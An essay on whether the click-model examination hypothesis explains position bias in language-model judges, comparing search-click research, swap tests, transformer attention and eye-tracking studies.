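# Does the examination hypothesis explain order effects in language-model judges?

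## Click models, language-model judges and the question between them

Click models are statistical models of how people choose from a ranked list, usually a page of search results. Search companies want to learn from clicks which results are good, but raw click counts are misleading because a result gets more clicks near the top of the page than it would further down. The usual explanation is that many users never look at the lower results. If a user finds what she needs in the second result and closes the page without seeing the eighth, the lack of a click on the eighth is not evidence about its quality.

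A language-model judge is a language model used to compare, rank or score candidate answers, typically the outputs of other models. Its verdicts can also depend on the candidates' order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave GPT-4 an open-ended question with two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. With the GPT-3.5 answer first, GPT-4 described it as more detailed and picked it. With the order reversed, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's. Both prompts contained both answers in full, and the model processed every word, so this is unlike a person failing to scroll down to a result.

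Click data and language-model judges both show order effects. For a judge, this means that the verdict changes solely because the candidates are presented in a different order. It is much less clear that the two effects have the same cause. The cause matters in practice because researchers who study clicks have spent nearly two decades building corrections that assume users don't look at some results.

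### The examination hypothesis

A user examines an item when she looks at it. The examination hypothesis is the claim that a user clicks on an item only if she examines it and finds it relevant, and that position affects clicks through examination. The idea goes back to *Predicting Clicks*, a 2007 paper in which Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno tried to predict how often users would click on new ads that had no history. An ad's position on the page could reduce its clicks by as much as 90%, so they had to separate the effect of the ad from the effect of its position. They wrote the chance of a click as the chance that the user sees the ad, given its position, multiplied by the chance that she clicks on it, given that she has seen it.

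That product rests on three assumptions. A user never clicks on an ad she has not seen. Once she has seen it, its position makes no further difference. And whether she sees it depends on the position alone, not on the ad itself or on its neighbours. Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, credit Richardson and colleagues with proposing the hypothesis and Nick Craswell's group with formalising it in 2008. Its simplest form is the position-based model:

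P(click on item i at rank k) = examination(k) × relevance(i)

Suppose that every user examines rank 1 and one user in ten examines rank 8. An item that 40% of users would click on if they saw it gets clicks from 40% of users at rank 1 but only 4% at rank 8. A worse item that 20% would click on if they saw it gets five times as many clicks at rank 1 as the better item gets at rank 8. If the examination probabilities are known, this bias is easy to correct by dividing each click rate by the probability of examination, which is the idea behind inverse propensity weighting. For the better item at rank 8, 4% divided by one tenth gives 40% again.

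Examination probabilities are hard to estimate. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out that the model can separate position from relevance only if the same item has appeared at several ranks. The average click rate at each rank can't stand in for examination, because a search engine tends to put better items higher, so the average mixes the effect of position with the quality of the items usually shown there.

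Of the three assumptions, the one that matters most for judges is that position has no effect after examination. People do not always behave that way (they may trust an item more because it ranks high, an effect known as trust bias), and a drop in clicks from rank to rank cannot by itself confirm it. Chapelle and Zhang also describe a logistic model in which an item's score and a position's score simply add up:

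log-odds of a click = score(item) + score(position)

This model also produces fewer clicks at lower ranks, but it does not represent whether users look at an item. Position could lower the score because users overlook the item, or because they see it and think less of it. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about what users looked at, or a prediction on which the two differ.

### The cascade model

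In the position-based model, a result at rank 3 has the same chance of being examined whichever results are at ranks 1 and 2. Chapelle and Zhang give a simple case where this assumption fails. Two results are equally relevant, and the user clicks on the upper one, is satisfied and leaves. The lower result gets no click because the upper one was good enough, so its rank alone does not explain the missing click.

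The cascade model describes that behaviour directly. The user starts at the top and decides about each result in turn. If she skips a result she always goes on to the next, and if she clicks she stops for good. The chance of a click at rank i is therefore the relevance of that item multiplied by the chance that she skipped everything above it:

P(click at rank i) = r(i) × (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(i−1))

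An item with a relevance of 0.4 at rank 3 gets a click with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, when the two items above it have relevances of 0.5 and 0.4. When those two items each have a relevance of 0.05, the probability rises to about 36%. Position still affects clicks only through examination, but examination now depends on the items above.

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008), Craswell, Taylor and their colleagues perturbed the rankings of a major search engine and tested which of four such accounts best fitted the resulting clicks. The hypotheses that attention simply decays down the ranks and that some users click indiscriminately on rank 1 both fitted poorly. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks, but it allows only one click per search, a restriction that later models loosen in various ways.

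Researchers have sometimes attributed too much to examination even when explaining clicks. Srikant and colleagues looked at sponsored results that had a click somewhere below them. Since users mostly scan downwards, they had almost certainly examined these results, so examination could not explain any remaining variation in clicks. Yet such a result drew on average 2.69 times as many clicks, relative to expectation, when the user had also clicked on something above it. Srikant and colleagues attribute this to the different intentions behind a single query. A person ready to buy a camera finds most camera ads relevant, while a person who is only reading about cameras finds few of them relevant. This is not an order effect, but the same method can test whether examination is responsible for one, by checking whether the effect persists where examination is almost certain, as it appears to be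 for a language-model judge.

### How people question a judge

There are three common ways to present candidates to a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or, if the instructions permit, declares a tie. In list-wise comparison, the judge sees three or more candidates and picks the best or ranks them all. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one candidate and gives it a number. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (10 candidates make 45 pairs, 20 make 190), while separate scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

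An order effect, in the sense used here, can occur only when a prompt contains several candidates. A reward model typically scores each response separately, so there is no order to change. This is partly why *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) leaves out reward models.

The standard check on a pairwise judge is the swap test, in which the experimenter asks for the same comparison twice, once in each order. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call a judge position-consistent on a pair if it picks the same candidate both times. Picking whichever candidate comes first both times is primacy, and picking whichever comes second both times is recency. They extend the test to longer lists by rotating the candidates so that each one occupies every position once.

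A change after a swap could also be noise, because many models sample their words at random and can give different verdicts on the same prompt. A careful swap test therefore includes a repeat in the original order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran this control on 100 pairs with four small open-weight judges, set to choose the most probable word at every step. Swapping the candidates changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge, while repeating the original order changed none.

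The literature uses "position bias" for both the share of verdicts that flip when the candidates are swapped and the overall lean towards one place, but these are different quantities. A judge that sees 100 pairs in both orders gives 200 verdicts, and it might flip on 30 of the pairs. If it picks whichever candidate comes first in 15 of those pairs and whichever comes second in the other 15, each place wins 100 verdicts and the lean is zero. If it picks whichever comes first in all 30, the first place wins 130 verdicts, or 65%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure the lean as the distance of that share from one half, which would be 0.15 here. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, they found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model also gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test,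 so a judge can give stable verdicts and still favour one place.

Order effects in judges have shrunk, at least in the strongest ones. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often verdicts changed when the order was swapped, then subtracted how often they changed when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. But the same experiment included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight had a clear position bias, in one case 24 verdicts in 100. At least five of them are fine-tuned versions of ordinary language models. All the prompts told the judge to ignore the order.

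### What a transformer does with the prompt

Whether examination could explain any of this depends on what it means for a judge to read. Nearly all current judges are decoder transformers or are built from one. Such a model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from other tokens.

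The step that moves information between tokens is attention. For a given token, the model computes a match score with each token it may draw on, and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

weight of token j for token i = exp(score(i, j)) ÷ sum of exp(score(i, l)) over all permitted tokens l

For example, match scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds the weighted sum of the tokens' contents to the vector of token i. A layer does this many times in parallel, with different learned ways of scoring a match.

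Two features of the design, the causal mask and position encoding, make the model sensitive to order. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers impose it because they train these models to predict the next token, which would be trivial if the model had access to it. A judge therefore encodes the first candidate without any information about the second, but encodes the second with the first available. Swapping the candidates reverses these roles. Most designs also encode position, because match scores computed from content alone would not depend on how far apart two tokens are. A common method rotates the vectors behind the match scores by an angle that grows with position, which makes the score depend on that distance. If each answer is 500 tokens long and the verdict follows directly, the second answer lies within about 500 tokens of the verdict and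 the first lies 500 to 1,000 tokens away. Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and the verdict then draws on that explanation too.

A language-model judge reads everything in the sense that every token of every candidate goes through every layer and has a path to the verdict, as long as the prompt fits within the model's input limit. A search user, by contrast, may close the page before result 8. In ordinary attention, no permitted token gets a weight of exactly zero, because the exponential used to compute the weights is always positive. Some models restrict certain layers to a window of recent tokens, in which case earlier material reaches the verdict in several steps.

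This only shows that the judge has access to each candidate, though, not how much each one contributes to the verdict. An attention weight of 0.0001 is above zero but may have no effect. A large weight doesn't prove influence either, since a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. A sentence's content can also travel through another token that has already absorbed it. A judge could process both answers completely and one could still influence the verdict more, because of its distance from the verdict, because the model encoded it with the other answer in view, or because of some unrelated bias learned in training. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data or the left-to-right architecture was the cause, but left the question to later work.

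The causal question is whether non-examination, or anything that works enough like it, produces the order effects of language-model judges. The practical question is whether, if it does not, the corrections that researchers built for clicks still work on verdicts. They could, because not every correction depends on the cause of the effect. Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders puts each candidate in each place once, which cancels a bias towards either place whatever its cause. But dividing a click count by an examination probability is sound only if users failed to look.

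## What the hypothesis predicts for a judge that reads every candidate

If examining a candidate means processing it, a judge that processes every candidate in full has an examination probability of 1 at every position. The position-based model multiplies examination by relevance, so its prediction then depends only on relevance. The cascade model makes the same prediction, since a reader who never stops early reaches every item regardless of what is above it.

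Read literally, the hypothesis predicts no order effect for a judge that reads every candidate, so a single reproducible effect refutes it. Shaik and colleagues have already found such effects. Swapping the candidates changed verdicts, while repeating the original order did not. Richardson and colleagues assumed for convenience that position makes no further difference once a person has seen the item, and that assumption fails here. The literal reading remains possible only where part of the prompt never reaches the model, for example because software cut off an overlong input.

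The hypothesis can therefore apply to judges only if "examination" means something weaker. One option is to treat looking as a matter of degree. Another is to drop the idea of looking and keep only the mathematical form, in which a position factor multiplies quality.

### Attention as a degree of looking

A transformer distributes its attention unequally, so a judge that reads every candidate could still be said to look harder at some than at others. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*. They study rerankers, language models that sort passages by relevance to a query, and link position bias to attention that varies across the list. They also cite the known tendencies of attention to fade with distance from the query and to give the earliest tokens large weights even when their content is unimportant.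 In a judge that gives its verdict after both answers, fading with distance would favour the second answer, while the large weights on early tokens could favour the first. Attention can therefore explain an order effect in either direction unless someone measures it.

To get a prediction from the graded reading, one has to say how attention enters the choice. The simplest way is to let it scale each candidate's score:

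log-odds that the first wins = a(1) × score(first) − a(2) × score(second)

Suppose the first place gets a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and both answers have a score of 2. The log-odds of the first answer winning are then 0.4, so it wins about 60% of the time. If both answers have a score of −2, the log-odds are −0.4 and the first wins only about 40% of the time. Moving a candidate from second place to first changes its log-odds by (a(1) − a(2)) times the sum of the two scores. The effect reverses when both answers are bad, because the judge gives less weight to the flaws in the second one. A score of zero would be whatever the judge expects of a typical answer. Other formulas are possible, but this one shows that an answer that gets more attention isn't always more likely to win.

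The attention also has to differ between the two places. If a judge pays little attention to the comparison as a whole, its verdicts move towards 50–50 in both orders and there is no order effect. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) discusses a limited-attention model of this sort, which multiplies the whole quality gap by a factor for each pair and predicts less decisive votes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. The paper found the opposite in 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Votes between versions of the same model were as one-sided as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would predict for a gap 37% larger. That result concerns people and doesn't test order effects, but it is a reason not to assume that attention must be limited in a comparison.

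An experiment could refute the graded reading by showing that the order effect remains when both places receive equal attention, or that changing the attention does not change the verdicts. But a large model computes many sets of attention weights in each of its many layers, and a researcher who picks the relevant weights after seeing the verdicts will probably find some that match them. The reading is therefore testable only if researchers fix the measure of attention in advance.

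### Any factor that multiplies quality

The formal reading makes no claim about what happens inside the judge. It says only that each place has a factor, and that a candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its quality multiplied by the factor of its place. For two candidates this gives

P(first wins) = w(1) × v(first) ÷ [w(1) × v(first) + w(2) × v(second)]

where w is the factor for the place and v is a positive measure of quality. In log-odds, the products become sums:

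log-odds that the first wins = [ln v(first) − ln v(second)] + ln[w(1) ÷ w(2)]

The term in the first brackets is the quality gap, and the last term is a constant. This is the order-shift model, a Bradley–Terry model with a constant b added for the candidate shown first. If the factor for the first place is 1.5 times the factor for the second, b is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

In a forced choice, the formal version of the examination hypothesis and its supposed rival are the same equation. A judge that has learned to prefer whichever answer comes first would fit it just as well as a judge that overlooks the second answer, so the verdicts are not evidence that w is an examination probability.

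The formal reading can be tested if each position has one factor for all pairs, because the shift in log-odds must then be the same for close and lopsided pairs, and for good and bad answers. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) instead let the factor vary by query when modeling clicks, because the effect of position seemed to depend on what kind of information users wanted. That's reasonable for search, where a query can have many results and many clicks. But a judge that sees one pair of answers per question provides only two observations, one for each order, and the model would have two free parameters to fit them, the gap and b. If the judge picks answer A 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, a gap of 0.675 and a b of 1.52 reproduce both numbers. Some gap and b will reproduce any other two numbers strictly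 between 0 and 1, so no result of this kind could contradict the model.

A model that passes a test it could have failed may still be wrong about the cause. Srikant and colleagues compared browsing models that attributed changes in click rates to examination, relevance or both. They found that one model could predict clicks better than another but predict relevance worse.

### A test for forced choices

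There is a version of the hypothesis that keeps missed examination as a real event and still makes predictions about a judge. Suppose that the judge weighs both candidates against each other with probability π. Otherwise it fails to take the comparison in and picks the first with probability q. Then

P(first wins) = π·σ(gap) + (1 − π)·q

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and the gap is the first candidate's quality advantage in log-odds. When q = 1, the formula resembles the idea that some users click indiscriminately on the result at rank 1. Craswell and Taylor tested that idea on click data, and it fitted poorly.

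The order-shift account gives instead

P(first wins) = σ(gap + b)

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to 21 language-model judges, with a separate b for each, and traces the form to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

On evenly matched pairs the two accounts can agree completely. With π = 0.8 and q = 1, missed examination gives the first candidate 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60. A shift of b = 0.405 also gives 0.60. They separate as the first candidate gets worse:

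| Gap (first minus second) | P(first wins), missed examination | P(first wins), order shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| −4 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| −6 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

At a gap of −4, an unbiased judge would pick the first candidate about 2% of the time. The shifted judge picks it 3% of the time, so the order effect has nearly vanished. The judge with missed examinations picks it 21% of the time. That rate would stay at or above 20% however bad the first candidate was, because in a fifth of cases this judge picks it regardless of quality. Missed examinations therefore cause errors even in easy pairs, where a constant shift has little effect.

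Swapping the order of a pair shows the same contrast. Under missed examination, moving a candidate from second place to first raises its chance of winning by (1 − π)(2q − 1). This gain doesn't depend on the gap between the candidates, so it is 0.20 for every pair in the example. Under the order shift, the gain shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.20 for evenly matched candidates to 0.09 at a gap of 2 and about 0.015 at a gap of 4.

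The expression also means that π cannot be determined from an order effect alone. A judge with π = 0.6 and q = 0.75 shows the same 0.20 change when the candidates are swapped, and a judge with q = 0.5 shows no order effect, however often it fails to compare them. But both parameters can be estimated from errors on very easy pairs. The error rate approaches (1 − π)q when the better candidate comes second and (1 − π)(1 − q) when it comes first, so the sum of the two rates approaches 1 − π.

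A benchmark made up mostly of close contests will hardly distinguish the two accounts, so the test requires pairs with large gaps. In 100 pairs with a gap of −1, the accounts predict about 42 and 36 wins for the first candidate, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 100 pairs with a gap of −4, they predict about 21 and 3.

The test also needs a measure of the gap between the two answers. The relevant gap is the one the judge perceives, tastes included, so it does little harm that verdicts mix quality with taste. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that pairwise verdicts cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's liking for a fixed feature of it, such as elaborate wording. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every way of dividing the credit between the two fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. A constant position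 term avoids this problem because the same pair can be shown in both orders. The problem is more serious for the graded reading, because extra attention that an answer attracts wherever it is placed would look just like higher quality.

A researcher with no outside measure of the gap can still sort the pairs into easy and hard ones and fit b separately in each group. If the order-shift model is right, b is the same in both groups. If missed examination is right, b is larger for the easier pairs. With the values above, it would be 0.405 for evenly matched pairs and about 1.46 for pairs whose true gap is 4.

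### Complications

Many judges choose the most probable word at every step, so they give the same verdict each time they see the same prompt. For these judges, π must be the share of prompts on which the judge fails to weigh the candidates, not the chance that it fails on any given call. The formula then describes the average over many pairs.

Some errors on easy pairs have nothing to do with order. The reference label may be wrong, or the judge may be poor at assessing quality. In either case, the judge will tend to pick the same candidate in both orders, so this test counts only errors that occur in one order but not the other.

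A more serious objection is that a judge might neglect only the second candidate. It could behave like the user in the cascade model, accepting the first answer if it is good enough and otherwise turning to the second. Such a judge would make few errors when the first answer was dreadful, because it would then read the second. It would err more when the first answer was respectable and the second much better. The easy pairs should therefore include some of this kind, or the test will not detect this neglect.

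A floor of errors would not prove missed examination either, because a shift that varies between pairs can produce a similar pattern. A judge might have a b near zero on most pairs and a b of 5 on a fifth of them. At a gap of −4, the first candidate would then win about 73% of the time within that fifth, which adds roughly 15 wins in 100 overall and looks much like a lapse. The errors would become rare only at still larger gaps. The test is therefore better at ruling out missed examination than at establishing it. If order-dependent errors disappear on easy pairs, the judge can't have been ignoring the comparison in a fifth of them.

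### A losing candidate is not missing data

A user who doesn't click a result may have rejected it or never seen it. Richardson and colleagues handled this ambiguity by counting every click as a view and adding an estimate of how often people saw an ad without clicking. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, treat clicks lost to position bias as missing feedback for the same reason. They contrast this with trust bias, which adds clicks that an item would not have received on its merits.

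A forced choice always records a win for one candidate and a loss for the other, so it leaves no missing judgment to fill in. If the judge picks the first answer without weighing the second, the record contains a false win and a false loss. The missed-examination formula also includes these false wins, since its second term, (1 − π)·q, adds wins for the first candidate that are not due to its quality. In that respect, a judge's lapse resembles trust bias more than it resembles an unseen search result.

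Forced choice also breaks the rule that only examined items get chosen. A judge that dislikes the first answer can pick the second without considering it, because it has to name a winner. If ties are allowed, the judge may declare a tie in some cases where it failed to compare the answers, and a study that drops ties will then underestimate how often this failure occurs.

### What to check in the experiments

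Missed examination makes four predictions that experiments on judges can check.

1. The direction of the effect is fixed by position. For search users the favoured place is the top. A judge might neglect a different place, but with the same prompt format it should be the same place from pair to pair. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports three judges on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, that all lean towards the later candidate. Among the 908 comparisons it classes as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model picked the later candidate in both orders 794 times and the earlier one once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38 out of 142, which is hardly a fixed direction. Checks of this kind need swapped pairs. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate an average lean towards the second answer on MT-Bench, but their interval includes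 zero, and one of the models they rank appeared second far more often than first.

2. The effect does not depend on how good the candidates are. In the position-based model, examination depends on the place alone, so two excellent answers and two poor ones should show the same order effect when the gap between them is the same. The order-shift model agrees. The graded formula above predicts a reversal, and a cascade-like judge should favour the first place more when the answer there is good.

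3. The effect persists at large gaps. This is the prediction on which missed examination and a constant shift differ most. Someone could rescue missed examination by letting π rise with the gap, on the grounds that a striking difference catches the judge's attention. But if π may take any value at any gap, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything about easy pairs.

4. The effect grows with the length of the list. If each place is examined with 0.8 times the probability of the one before it, the second of two candidates has an examination probability of 0.8 and the last of ten has 0.13. The graded reading also suggests growth, because attention weights add up to one and more candidates must share them. The order-shift model covers only pairs. Extending it to lists requires a separate constant for each place, and the model doesn't say how those constants should change as the list gets longer.

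### Published attempts

No published study appears to have fitted a click model, with an estimated probability of examination, to a language-model judge's verdicts. The closest work is by Qiao and colleagues, who use inverse propensity weights to train a reranker. They shuffled the top 20 passages for each of 3,000 queries ten times and used as propensities how often the reranker moved a passage from each input position to each output position. An unbiased reranker would move passages from every input position to a given output position equally often, so these frequencies measure the order effect itself but don't show whether the reranker examined any passage. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) uses language models to estimate what human users examined, not what a model examined.

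## Evidence from people who skip options and people who see them all

A click log does not record which results a user overlooked, so much of the support for the examination hypothesis came from eye trackers. These record fixations, moments of about 200 to 300 milliseconds when the gaze rests on one spot. Researchers treat a fixation on a search result as a sign that the person took in at least part of it, because the jumps between fixations are too quick for much reading.

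### What people look at before they click

In *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004) asked students to answer ten questions using Google, and got complete eye-tracking data from 26 of the 36 they recruited. Across 397 queries, participants took an average of 7.78 seconds to choose a link. They looked at the first and second results for almost the same time and at the third for much less, but clicked the first far more often than the second. Attention dipped again around ranks 6 and 7, where the visible part of the page usually ended, and was roughly equal from there to rank 10. Examination therefore depended partly on where the screen ended, and rank mattered less once people started to scroll.

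A year later, *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reported which results participants had viewed before each click, with usable data from 29 of 34 students. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they probably describe the same experiment. The participants' average age, the numbers of men and women, and the number who mainly used Google all match.

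| Result | Viewed before a click on result 1 | Viewed before a click on result 3 | Viewed before a click on result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.7% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 18.2% |

These figures strongly support the claim that people skip results. Before clicking the first result, participants had looked at the fifth less than 9% of the time, so the lack of a click on the fifth is almost no evidence of its quality.

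The figures fit the cascade model less well. Under that model, a user looks at every result above the one she clicks and none below it. But more than half of the clicks on the first result came after a look at the second, and many people who clicked lower down had no recorded look at some of the results above. Tracker error explains part of the unrecorded looking, since the tracker missed about 9% of looks at the first result even when the participant then clicked on it. The percentages for result 5 are all multiples of one eleventh, so they may rest on as few as 11 clicks.

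Joachims and colleagues used the scanning pattern to get more reliable information from clicks. If a user clicks on the third result and skips the second, she has probably seen both, so the researchers counted the click as a preference for the third over the second. These inferred preferences agreed with human relevance judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time.

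They also tried inferring that users preferred a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it. But a user who blindly clicked the first link every time would have seemed to choose correctly 62.4% of the time, because Google usually puts the better link first. Similarly, a test set in which the better candidate usually comes first would make a primacy-biased judge look more accurate than it is.

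### What happens when the order changes

Viewing rates alone cannot separate the effect of a position from the effect of what usually appears there. Joachims and colleagues therefore ran a further phase in which they altered Google's results before participants saw them. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results in reverse order. Usable eye data came from six people in the first group and five in each of the others. None of the participants suspected any manipulation. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) add in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* that they assigned people to the groups at random.

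When the results were reversed, the average rank of a clicked link moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and the number of clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The shift in rank is compatible with the position-based model, because some clicks will follow the good results down the list even if examination at each rank stays the same. The eye-tracking data are harder to reconcile with the model, because participants looked at significantly more results when the order was reversed. Their examination depended on what they had found near the top, as in the cascade model, and not on rank alone.

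People also clicked on less relevant results when the order was reversed. Among clicks on the top five positions, the clicked result's average relevance rank on its page (1 is best) was 3.27 in the reversed condition and 2.67 in the other two, according to the relevance judges. Joachims and colleagues call this a quality bias. Users may click a link on a page of poor results but skip the same link on a page of good ones, so a click is at most evidence that a result was better than the alternatives the user saw.

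### Search pages with AI summaries

Search pages have changed since those experiments. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) tested pages with an AI-generated summary above ten ordinary links. Its 36 participants each completed ten search tasks on simulated Google pages in late 2025. On average, they looked at the summary for 27.3 seconds per page and at all the links together for 14.8 seconds, although the links took up 2.7 times as much space.

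Attention to the links still fell with rank, at least at first. Fixation time per word was about 100 milliseconds for the first link, 70 for the second and 36 for the seventh. It then rose to 54 for the ninth, but fewer participants contributed to the figures for the lowest links. Participants also spent about four times as long looking at the part of the page visible without scrolling as at the rest. They looked at the lower part less often, but individual fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts. This fits a model in which people either examine an item or don't, though it doesn't show how well they understood what they saw.

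The summary was always at the top, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its position from that of its content. Allawati and colleagues suspect that interest in the content mattered, because an earlier eye-tracking study had found that the first ordinary result attracted more attention than the ads above it. In their comparison with earlier work, the first link received 31% of fixation time on pages with only links, 20% under a single direct answer and 9% under an AI summary. The comparison is loose because the studies used different pages and participants, but it fits the idea that people examine results less when there is useful material above them.

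### Changing the order on a live search engine

Eye-tracking studies can follow only a few dozen people, while a search engine can alter the order of results for many users and record their clicks. When Craswell and Taylor did this, the cascade model did best at the early ranks. The blog post *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007) reports that the most accurate model lower on the page was a baseline that assumes users look at every result and judge each on its merits. Craswell and his co-authors suggested that people click on the first good result near the top, but scan the whole list before choosing if nothing there is good enough.

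Position seemed to have little further effect on people who had reached the lower search results. This fits the roughly equal attention that Granka and colleagues found at ranks 6 to 10. It also matters for judges, because the literal examination hypothesis predicts that position has no effect on a reader who examines everything.

Chapelle and Zhang compared the models in another way, using 58 million search sessions from the United Kingdom. For each link that had appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, they held back the sessions in which it ranked first, fitted each model to the other sessions and predicted the link's click rate at rank 1. The cascade model did better than the position-based model and about as well as the logistic model. But they could test the cascade model only on sessions with exactly one click.

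Their own model was the most accurate. It lets a user click on a result, find it unsatisfactory and continue. An unsatisfied user examines the next result with a fixed probability, and the best value for this was 0.9. The chance that she examines the second result is therefore

examination(2) = 0.9 × (1 − probability that result 1 satisfied her)

When users searched for "myspace", 97% clicked on www.myspace.com if it was at rank 1, but only 11% did if it was at rank 2 below uk.myspace.com. On average, moving a link from first to second place roughly halved its click rate. The logistic model, using the sessions in which the link wasn't first, therefore predicted a rate of only 21% for first place, while Chapelle and Zhang's model predicted 95%. In their model, only about 11% of users (0.11 ÷ 0.97) must have examined the link at rank 2. With a continuation probability of 0.9, uk.myspace.com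 must then have satisfied about 87% of users.

Chapelle and Zhang conclude that most users never looked at the second link. That is plausible, but they inferred it from clicks. A person who saw both addresses might have preferred the British one. If the British address was still on the page when www.myspace.com came first, that preference cannot explain a click rate of 97%. If it was absent, preference could explain both numbers, even if users looked at every link. The example shows that a single position factor cannot fit every query, but it is weaker evidence about what people saw.

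Some researchers give different kinds of query their own position effects. Click rates fall faster down the page when people want one particular website. Chapelle and Zhang attribute this to the quality of the top result, not to the kind of query. The top result for those searches is usually excellent, so people have little reason to look further.

### When examination is not enough

As described earlier, sponsored results with a click below them drew 2.69 times as many clicks when there was also a click above, which Srikant and colleagues attribute to users' intentions rather than to examination. The 99% confidence interval was only plus or minus 0.05, but the analysis assumes that people scan from top to bottom. When they checked this using consecutive clicks, only about 5% of pairs moved up the page by more than two positions. But the order of clicks is an imperfect guide to what people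 saw. In the table above, participants had a recorded look at the first result before only 54.5% of clicks on the fifth. If sponsored results were as easy to miss as that, and a click higher up meant the user had certainly seen the sponsored result, differences in examination could produce a ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.545, or about 1.8. The observed ratio is well above that, so the conclusion holds even if the assumption is off by a fairly large amount.

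Rank can also change how people judge a result they have examined, an effect called trust bias. Joachims and colleagues tested for it with the top two links, because participants looked at these about equally often. Other people had judged which of the two looked more promising. With results in their normal order, participants who clicked on only one of the two chose the better link 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it came second. If order did not affect the choice, these shares should have been about the same. Joachims and colleagues concluded that people trusted Google to put the better result first.

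Even if two links are viewed about equally often overall, some users may click before seeing both. In the first phase, participants who clicked on the first link had looked at the second only 56.8% of the time. A cascade user with no trust in Google would also favour the first link. If she clicks on a better link with probability 0.5 and a worse one with probability 0.3, the better link gets 77% of the clicks when it comes first and 54% when it comes second. Comparing 19 out of 20 with 2 out of 7 therefore doesn't separate the effect of trust from the effect of stopping early.

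The swapped condition makes it possible to exclude some of the cases where participants stopped after the upper link. On pages where the relevance judges preferred Google's original first result to its original second, participants clicked on the preferred link on 20 of 36 pages (56%) in the normal order, and on 9 of 36 pages (25%) when it came second. Some of them had already found what they wanted in the upper link. On the 24 swapped pages where they did not click on the upper link, they clicked on the preferred link 7 times (29%), still about half the rate when it came first.

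For examination alone to explain this, about half of the people who passed over the upper link must have missed the one directly below it. The viewing data make that unlikely but don't rule it out. The comparison also used only a handful of participants, with different people in each condition, and the participants chose their own searches. It is reasonable evidence for trust bias, but it doesn't measure the size of that bias precisely.

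Trusting a high rank makes sense when a search engine has sorted the results, because rank is then evidence of quality. In a swap test, the order is no evidence of which answer is better. A judge might still have learned to favour one position, but that preference would need another explanation. Some later click models include terms for trust bias that are separate from the probability of examination.

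### People who meet every option

Tests that make people take in every option before choosing are a closer comparison for language-model judges. In *Order in Choice* (2009), Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave people two to five samples of wine, one at a time, and then asked them to name their favourite. The tasters did not know that all the samples in a series were the same wine. They chose the first sample much more often than chance would predict, which is about a fifth of the time in a series of five. People who knew a lot about wine also tended to favour the last sample in the longer series.

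Everyone tasted all the wines, so no one's choice of the first can be explained by a failure to taste the others. The effect may not have come entirely from the comparison, though, because a first sip can dull the palate and make the same wine taste different the second time. Identical samples also show only how people choose when quality is equal, which is when a constant shift and missed examination are hardest to tell apart.

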